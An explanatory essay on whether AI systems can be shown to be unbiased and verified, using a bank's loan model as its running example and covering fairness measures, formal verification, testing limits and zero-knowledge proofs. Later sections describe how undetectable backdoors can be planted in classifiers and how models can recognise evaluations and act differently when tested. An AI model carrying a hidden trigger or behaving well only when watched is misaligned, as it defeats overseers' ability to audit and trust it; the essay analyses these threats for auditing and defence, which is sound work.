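This helps to explain why critics of the lists talk past each other. Publishing the bank's error rates would satisfy a technocrat but would hardly interest someone who objects to the bank's power over its customers. However, a discussion at one university cannot show how common each worldview is, or that there are only four. The explanation also fits some disagreements better than others. An EU official and an American one could both be technocrats who want to measure the bias in those pictures of bank managers, and share a view of how people come to know things, but still disagree about what the pictures should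 look like because their politics differ.

### The defence of vague principles

Defenders of the lists think agreement requires vague wording and expect standards and courts to supply the detail later, as judges did with "reasonable care". There is good evidence that vague wording makes agreement easier. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) argue in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* that the EU's guidelines left "trustworthy AI" open so that lawyers, ethicists and industry could all support the same project. The reactions to GSA's clause also support this. Several critics were relieved when the agency cut most of the language on unbiased AI, and Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah".

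Agreement of this kind can hide whose demands prevailed. Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude from a close reading of the guidelines that industry's demands dominate the ethical ones. A vague rule also lets whoever applies it decide what it means, at least until a court disagrees. In the American case, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology prefers GSA's shorter clause but warns that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly.

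The evidence that precision follows is weaker. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) supports the defence in principle, describing OMB's earlier memos on AI as "intermediate instruments" that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures. Tidjon and Khomh's companion study counted 121 attempts to implement AI principles, including 28 pieces of software, 20 laws and regulations, and 16 methods for assessing algorithms. But another 26 were guidelines, which may be as vague as the principles they implement, and only eight were standards. The attempts came from 14 countries, while the principles came from 29. Progress in Europe has since been slow, with one harmonised standard published by October 2026.

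GSA's clause became easier to apply because officials mostly removed the term "ideological neutrality", without working out what it requires, and fell back on "reasonable efforts", which contract lawyers already know how to argue about. Tillipman thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. The revision supports the comparison with reasonable care in one respect, since a familiar legal standard replaced an unfamiliar principle. It also suggests that some principles will be dropped when people try to turn them into rules.

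Courts can add detail only if somebody brings them cases. A refused loan applicant may never learn that the model made a mistake, whereas a pedestrian hit by a car knows she is injured and usually knows who did it. Judges may therefore see too few cases to build up a body of examples. People also can't use the American order to sue the government, because it creates no right that anyone can enforce against it. Disputes between agencies and vendors are a more promising source of cases, because a vendor that loses a contract has the money and the motive to ask a judge what the clause means.

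Time will also help with some gaps more than others. A standards committee could probably decide quickly whether responsibility and accountability are the same thing, and engineers can develop tests for principles that have none. But if the committee had to decide what the pictures of bank managers should look like, European and American governments would instruct their members to give different answers.

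## Whether a model can be shown to be unbiased

Governments disagree about what an unbiased model would look like, but even a bank that stays out of the politics has to know what to test. Tidjon and Khomh name three biases that they call intrinsic to AI models: selection bias, reproducibility bias and reporting bias. In their abstract, they illustrate selection bias with race, gender and colour, describe reporting bias as results that don't reflect reality, and don't explain reproducibility bias. A bias may also come from the data, or from the people who run the tests and publish the results. Each source needs a different remedy, and the bank could do little about a bias that really was intrinsic to the model.

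### Selection bias

Selection bias arises when the examples that developers use to train or test a system differ systematically from the people it will be used on. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found this bias in two standard sets of photographs for testing face analysis software, in which 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people had lighter skin. They built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They used it to test three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The table gives the percentage of wrong guesses.

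| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The choice of test photographs can hide such a gap. In one older set, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's product had kept the same error rate for each group, it would have been wrong about 2.2 percent of that set.

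The study didn't establish what caused the gap, because the companies had not disclosed their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that people with darker skin more often had facial shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training photographs. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) gives some support to the idea that skin colour is not the whole explanation. In its experiments, skin type by itself had a minimal effect. Balancing the training data may not be enough to remove bias. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites a Pew Research Center study that trained several models on equal numbers of men and women. Every model was still somewhat better at identifying one sex.

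Language models raise the same concern in hiring. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination. That month *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reported an audit of 14 language models, based on a method economists had developed for testing human employers. The audit used four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real job advertisements, or 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models had to say, yes or no, whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

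A pair affects the result only if the model treats its two candidates differently. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results lose significance after a correction for testing so many models. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points.

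Gao and colleagues suspect that the change came from the later stages of training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. They did not test this, and their sample includes only one model from 2023. Still, a bias that changes direction between versions seems to depend on the data and on what developers do afterwards, rather than being intrinsic to AI.

A model's bias also depends on how people use it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advertisement led some models to favour non-White candidates, while phrases about cultural fit put those candidates at a disadvantage. The study gave the models an explicit label for race, which employers would rarely do. Even so, a model could favour different groups under different wording and still have an average gap of zero between them.

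The bank couldn't rely on paired names to test its scoring model. The formula doesn't use names, so the gap between paired names would be zero even if the formula took 30 points off everyone in a mostly minority postcode. To detect that penalty, the bank has to compare its decisions about real members of each group.

### Reproducibility bias

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, call a finding reproducible if its code and data are available and the data are correctly analysed. A program can repeat a mistake, so getting the same number twice is not enough. They studied data leakage, a mistake in which a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. Suppose the bank's records include the number of reminder letters each borrower received. A model could predict past defaults very well from that number,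 but the number would not help it assess new applicants, who have not received any letters.

Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers, and sorted leakage into eight types. They then re-examined several papers that claimed complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of these claims failed because of leakage, and without it the complex models did not do substantially better. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose a standard information sheet that would expose them. Leakage is a bias in the ordinary sense, because it tends to make models look better than they are, but it comes from the people who prepare the data and run the tests.

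Another problem is that a large language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities the model supplies. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. Gao and colleagues used this setting and described the resulting decisions as deterministic, but they may not have been.

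Part of the reason is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because the same additions in the same order can give the same result every time. But providers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. An answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a difference in the last digit can reverse the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores.

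Engineers can remove much of this variation. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab has published routines that give the same result whatever the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to use them. The variation also depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, in tests of two 16-bit formats, the probability of the top token varied at least four times as much in BF16 as in FP16.

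This variation probably did not produce the gaps in the hiring audit. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so it would mostly affect borderline candidates. There is also no obvious reason it would help one race more than the other. It adds noise rather than bias to an audit, but a borderline candidate could still get a different answer when the system is busy.

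Silent updates are a more serious problem for auditors. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may replace a model without changing its name, and an audit would then describe a model no longer in use.

### Reporting bias

Reporting bias comes from people, because they decide which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that companies use in their marketing. Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of their models and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models.

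Publishing only the best-scoring version of a model can raise its score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95 percent margin, publishing the better of two identical entries adds about 6 points on average.

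Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test several versions, and that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. This is true, but random variation between scores is also why picking the higher one helps. The more important disagreement is about the size of the gain, which LMArena estimated at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April, still lets companies test several versions privately. The site marks the winning version's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This should remove most of the luck from that score, but the other versions' results remain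 unpublished.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. It is unclear how common this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on nine benchmarks that leading companies had reported with their results on ten that the companies hadn't. If the companies had trained for the benchmarks they reported, their models should have done better on those. The comparison found no statistically significant sign of this, though with so few benchmarks it could easily have missed a small effect.

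For bias, the bigger problem may be that developers publish too little. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their model releases with 248 later sources, most of them independent. Developers' reporting on bias was sparse and declining, while outsiders covered it more broadly and rigorously. Interviews revealed that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help with sales or compliance.

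A bank could also mislead people by calculating several measures of fairness and reporting only the one its model passed. It would not need to hide the model or publish a false figure.

### Why "unbiased" has no single meaning

Suppose the bank runs an experiment to find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It lends to 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, whatever their scores. Half of group A default, but only 20 percent of group B. The bank then looks at whom the model had flagged as high-risk and would normally have refused. Four quantities describe the results for each group:

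- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who default.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model flags.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who default.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate or false-alarm rate, is the share of people who repay but whom the model flags anyway.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these quantities constrain each other:

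FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula follows from counting people. Out of N applicants, the model correctly flags N × p × TPR defaulters. For each defaulter it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who repay. Dividing the number of false alarms by the N × (1 − p) people who repay gives the false-alarm rate.

Now suppose that TPR and PPV are both 0.8 in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
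|---|---|---|
| People who default (p) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Defaulters flagged (TPR) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Flagged people who default (PPV) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Repayers flagged (FPR) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

For group A, the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B, 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The bank can truthfully claim that flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups and that the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. But among applicants who would have repaid, those from group A are four times as likely to be refused as those from group B.

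The bank could bring group A's false-alarm rate down to 5 percent, but only by changing TPR or PPV. If PPV stayed at 0.8, TPR would fall to 0.2, and the model would miss 400 of the 500 defaulters. If TPR stayed at 0.8, PPV would have to rise to 0.94, so a flag would be more likely to be correct in group A than in group B. The bank would also need a much better model of group A.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. Even if high-risk ratings were equally accurate for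 both groups (equal PPV) and identified the same share of reoffenders in each (equal TPR), that difference alone would make Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that output probabilities. They considered three conditions:

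1. Among people in either group who get a score of, say, 30 percent, 30 percent should default (calibration).
2. People who repay should get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who default should get the same average score in both groups.

A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. This also applies to human decision-makers, so the bank couldn't avoid the conflict by returning the work to its loan officers. For yes-or-no flags, the conflict also disappears if the model raises no false alarms, since PPV is then 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups.

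The conflict can be small in practice. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) showed in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if people accept slight differences between groups, many models can satisfy measures that seem incompatible. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that even approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but how restrictive this is depends on what counts as "nearly". If 22 percent of group A defaulted instead of 50 percent, its false-alarm rate would be 5.6 percent, very close to group B's 5 percent. At the original 50 percent, the difference is 15 points, which few people would consider slight.

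### Choosing a measure and defending it

One reply is that the bank needs to satisfy only the measure that suits its purpose. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against treating equal false-alarm rates as a measure of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further, arguing that most of the statistical measures are not necessary for fairness. A response summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts this for some systems but holds that the measures are relevant, and may be necessary, for some of the most widely used systems.

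The model's purpose seems to matter. If the bank refuses everyone the model flags, false alarms deny loans to people who would have repaid them, so there is a good case for limiting the difference in false-alarm rates. If it offers flagged customers free debt advice instead, false alarms do little harm, and it matters more whether the model misses people in trouble. Chouldechova makes a similar distinction between risk scores that lead to harsher penalties and those that lead to help.

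People may not agree on the right measure of fairness, even for one purpose. In the study *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose measures of fair outcomes for a credit-scoring system. Only six used the same measure for every characteristic they considered.

Even after choosing a measure, the bank has to decide how to express the difference, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that this choice can change the verdict. False-alarm rates of 1 and 4 percent differ by three points, but one is four times the other. A five-point limit would allow this, but a rule that neither rate may exceed twice the other would not.

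Existing rules leave much of this open. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify a measure. New York City's law on hiring software specifies a comparison of selection rates, but a program could pass that test and still discriminate in other ways, as *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators should make organisations justify their criteria and the burdens that result. Under *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework, Canadian organisations would document their choice, involve the affected communities, report several measures and set limits.

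These proposals are sensible, but an auditor could check the bank's choice only if the framework required it to state all of the following before the test:

- **The groups and the outcome.** The bank would name the groups it compares, define default, and explain how it learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.
- **The measure and the limit.** For example, false-alarm rates may differ by at most five percentage points.
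- **The uncertainty.** The bank would give a margin of error, which is about 4 points for the 15-point gap in the experiment.
- **The cost.** The bank would report the measures its model fails and who bears the consequences.
- **The version tested.** An auditor would need to know the model, its settings and the date of the test.
- **All the results.** The bank would publish the result for every model and measure it tried, so that it couldn't pick a winner afterwards.

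The bank's model would clearly fail under the five-point limit, but no auditor could apply Tidjon and Khomh's own rule, that training data "must not contain bias", to the bank's experiment. The records are accurate, but the difference in default rates may reflect past disadvantage, such as lower pay or higher interest rates for group A. An auditor could verify every number in the bank's statement and still be unable to determine whether it is fair for group A to bear the consequences of that difference.

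## Whether a model's behaviour can be verified

An auditor might hope to verify how the bank's model will behave, even if nobody can settle whether a difference in default rates is fair. The motto "never trust, always verify" depends on this being possible. The auditor could prove that the model behaves properly on every input of a certain kind, or test it on many inputs and count the failures.

### What a proof needs

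In ordinary software, engineers prove that a program M has a property P, which they write M ⊨ P. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes adding a third item for machine learning:

D, M ⊨ P

D describes the data, including data the model has not yet been given. For the bank, M is the scoring model with its weights fixed, P could be the rule that a score never falls when only income rises, and D could be every applicant with an income between zero and €500,000.

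P has to be a formal statement, such as the income rule or the contract that fewer than 3 percent of approved applicants default. Wing warns that some desirable properties, such as transparency, may never be stated formally, and that verification will be limited to those that are.

D is a problem when a property depends on who applies. No lending model keeps defaults under 3 percent for every conceivable population, so the bank would have to describe its future applicants in D and prove the property for them. Wing asks how anyone could trust that description, since it probably rests on the same assumptions as the model. She suggests checking it with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description simple enough for a person to inspect and refining it. If a recession then changes who applies, the proof remains mathematically valid but no longer covers the bank's actual applicants.

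### A proof for a tiny network

Many neural networks are built from a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input, x, and one output:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y stays below 0.25 whenever x is between 0.9 and 1.1. Trying 0.9, 1 and 1.1 gives −0.1, 0 and 0.1, but there are infinitely many values in between. Interval arithmetic handles them all at once by tracking the lowest and highest value at each step:

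1. 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither.
2. The highest possible y is therefore 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, and the lowest is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3.

This range from interval arithmetic is correct but too wide to prove the property. The 1.2 in step 2 occurs only when x is 1.1, and the 0.9 only when x is 0.9, but x cannot be both. Simplifying gives y = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the property is true.

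The engineer can also fix the interval method by splitting the range. For x between 0.9 and 1, it gives −0.2 to 0.1, and for x between 1 and 1.1, it gives −0.1 to 0.2. Both results stay below 0.25, which completes the proof. The best current tools combine the two fixes by tracking how each value depends on the input and splitting the problem when the bounds are still too loose.

### Why larger networks are harder

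Both ReLUs in the example stay positive throughout the range. In a larger network, many could be either positive or zero, and each combination is a separate case. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) identified flaws in the proof, repaired them, and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single layer.

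Some networks can be verified even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues applied their tool to 45 prototype networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLUs, and it could skip most of the cases it would otherwise have to check. They proved, for example, that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close enough and on a collision course. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table it was supposed to match. The slowest of their published robustness checks took about four hours.

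Researchers now compare such tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The table gives some examples.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable within a given region |
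| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right in certain situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
| Database and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay within bounds, and a larger input gives a larger output |
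| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The participants vote on which problems belong in that track, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. Most of the properties are local, like DeepZ's guarantees, so a proof about one photograph doesn't cover the next. The rule that a larger input must give a larger output is closer to what the bank needs, since the bank's income rule has the same form.

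Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One did so 955 times, and the winner did so once. Rounding adds a small uncertainty, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

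Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, with some loss of accuracy. One image classifier in the competition was right about 84 percent of test images, and a tool could prove that its answers for 66 percent of all test images would stay correct under very small changes to the pixels. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 percent.

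Language models are much harder to verify. Even small ones have billions of parameters, and their inputs are harder to describe than a range of pixel values. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. In the competition's sentence problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the tools avoid this difficulty by verifying only the small classifier that takes that list as input. A developer would still need to define a property such as "never helps anyone commit fraud" formally.

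### What clean tests establish

Where proof is impossible, developers test. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester tries it n times on independent cases drawn from the same kind of use. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly:

p = 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.1 percent. If customers then use the model ten million times, a failure rate at that limit would produce 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. The tester would need 30 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one expected failure in those ten million uses.

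The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the tests match how the model will be used, and testers often break these assumptions. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions are not 3,000 independent trials, because a model that handles a question well will probably handle its rewordings well. Uses may also change after release. For example, a bank might test its invoice agent on local suppliers and then start buying abroad.

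An adversary can deliberately break the assumptions behind random testing, because he chooses the inputs. Suppose only one in a million invoices from honest suppliers contains wording that makes the bank's agent misbehave. Random testing would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds the wording can put it in every invoice he sends, and the agent will then fail on nearly all of them.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

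The person who trained the model may be the adversary. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor, and it sells customers advice on how to change a few minor digits in their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier always approves them.

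One way to build this uses a digital signature, the same kind of code that a payment agent can use to prove its identity. Snoogle adds a hidden component that reads the minor digits as a signature on the rest of the application and changes the decision if the signature is valid. Snoogle can compute valid signatures with its secret key, but a tester without the key would have to forge one. As long as the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of querying will find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This method works for any model, but an inspector who could read the model's weights might notice the extra component.

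Another construction defeats even that inspector. Training usually starts from random numbers, and Snoogle tampers only with these numbers, then runs the standard training procedure on the correct data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody can efficiently tell the result from an honestly trained model, even with the weights and the training data. Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. It covers two fairly simple kinds of model, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, and does not establish that someone could do the same to a large language model.

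Formal verification does not avoid the result. A correct verifier would never certify a backdoored classifier as robust to small changes. If it could quickly certify honest classifiers, it could distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore fail on honest classifiers too, so a missing certificate does not help the bank determine whether its classifier has a backdoor.

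The danger is smaller when the attacker can only slip false examples into someone else's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that such an attack works only if the training process learns the backdoor's secret rule from labelled examples. A defender who has the model's weights and the same number of examples can learn the rule too, and a rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted. The results of experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theory. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and before the first attack the attacker may be the only one who has any.

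A bank may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. If it rounded every loan amount to the nearest €100 before scoring, a signal hidden in the last two digits would disappear. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related defence that adds random noise to the inputs, but it fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and prepares for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) gives methods that provably remove or weaken some undetectable backdoors, provided the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern. To rely on these methods, the bank would also have to assume that loan repayment follows such a pattern.

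### Models that recognise tests

Even a model that no one has tampered with can undermine a test if it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model did best. All three families now have newer models, which are probably better still.

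Recognising a test when asked, thinking about it unprompted and acting on it are three different things. The evidence on whether such awareness changes behaviour is mixed. According to the review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group of researchers found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

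Developers check whether a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model did so at similar rates in safety tests and in real use, except in one test that used prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. The report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously, since all six models it examined represented test prompts and real prompts differently internally.

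Even partial recognition can greatly weaken a test. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean tests provide information about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. Over ten million uses, that allows up to 100,000 failures instead of 10,000. The tester cannot correct for this because she doesn't know how many tests the model recognised.

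Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it concludes its actions have no consequences. That conclusion is dangerous when the test environment has a gap in its isolation, as several did in 2026.

### Reading the model from the inside

If a model's behaviour can mislead, an auditor might examine the calculations that produce it. Interpretability research aims to make this possible, and auditors who have a model's weights can already use some of its methods. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers located an internal signal related to recognising tests, strengthened or suppressed it, and saw safety-related behaviour change. An auditor could therefore run a safety test twice, once with the signal suppressed, and compare the results, but a bank that rents its model over the internet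 cannot do this because it doesn't have the weights.

However, auditors need to be careful when interpreting a model's internals. The calculations in a language model are so entangled that researchers often train a simpler stand-in network to imitate part of it, using features that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the stand-in's features indicate that a user is asking about growing a pathogen. After the request is slightly reworded, the features indicate workplace culture instead, and an auditor relying on them would let the request through.

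Researchers tested stand-ins for five families of small language models by replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. They scored the overlap from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (the same features). Averaged over the layers, the scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. Some of the instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2, a small model from 2019, changed its prediction of the next token for 21 percent of these substitutions.

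Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification to prove a limit on how far a stand-in can depart from the part of the model it imitates, which they believe nobody had done before for a language model. Retraining one of GPT-2's stand-ins for verification tightened the limit by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place under rewording. Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately. For now, interpretability can give an auditor good reasons to suspect a model but much weaker grounds for clearing it.

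### Proofs written by AI

AI has greatly reduced the work involved in formal verification. Two people had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a tool called Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. It beat several tools that research groups had developed over many years.

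AI can also help to write the proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) calls language models unsuitable as verifiers on their own, because they produce plausible steps that may be wrong. But a separate program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that proposed it. In *ConVer* (2026), language models write formal statements of what each part of a program requires and guarantees, and a checker tests whether the program meets them. The method succeeded on six or seven of 11 difficult programs, depending on the model. All the models were small or inexpensive, so stronger ones would probably do better.

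These proofs concern ordinary software. They could help the bank verify the gateway that compares account numbers, because its rule is short and exact, but they help less with the neural network behind it. Someone still has to describe future applicants and choose the right property to prove, because a checker can confirm a proof of the wrong one just as easily. Proofs can also be too large. A single input can refute a property, but a proof has to show that the property holds for every input, and theorists expect that for some networks even the shortest proof is enormous.

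### Proving which computation ran

Zero-knowledge proofs answer a different question. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* explains them with a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A citizen can prove that she qualifies without revealing her income. The software first rewrites the rule as a series of additions and multiplications, C, and she then proves that she knows a secret value w for which

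C(x, w) = y

Here x is the public threshold, w is her income, and y is the result, "eligible". A neural network fits the same pattern, with its weights as part of the secret. ReLU is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the prover instead shows that each ReLU's input and output appear as a pair in a table of correct values.

If every decision came with such a proof, silent updates would no longer be a problem for auditors. But like remote attestation, the proof shows only which computation ran, not whether it was good, so every fraudulent approval by Snoogle's classifier would still come with a valid proof.

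Proving that the training ran correctly would go further. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those is enough to plant a backdoor. The bank could supply the numbers itself, but this protects it only if Snoogle contributes nothing except computing power. If the bank is also paying for Snoogle's expertise in designing the training, there is no standard procedure to check against. The technology for proving training is also less mature. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* found that research concentrates on proving what a finished model computed, with much less work on training and data preparation. It cites a proposal for making the whole process verifiable which, by its own account, nobody had built.

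### Whether continuous checking makes up for weak checks

Supporters of zero trust such as Tidjon and Khomh can reply that checking continues after release, so a weak check beforehand need not be the last one. Continuous checking removes some of the difficulties. The bank can check the model on the people who actually apply, so it no longer has to guess what future applicants will be like. A model that behaves well only in tests will also eventually be caught if someone examines its real work and the model cannot predict which cases they will examine.

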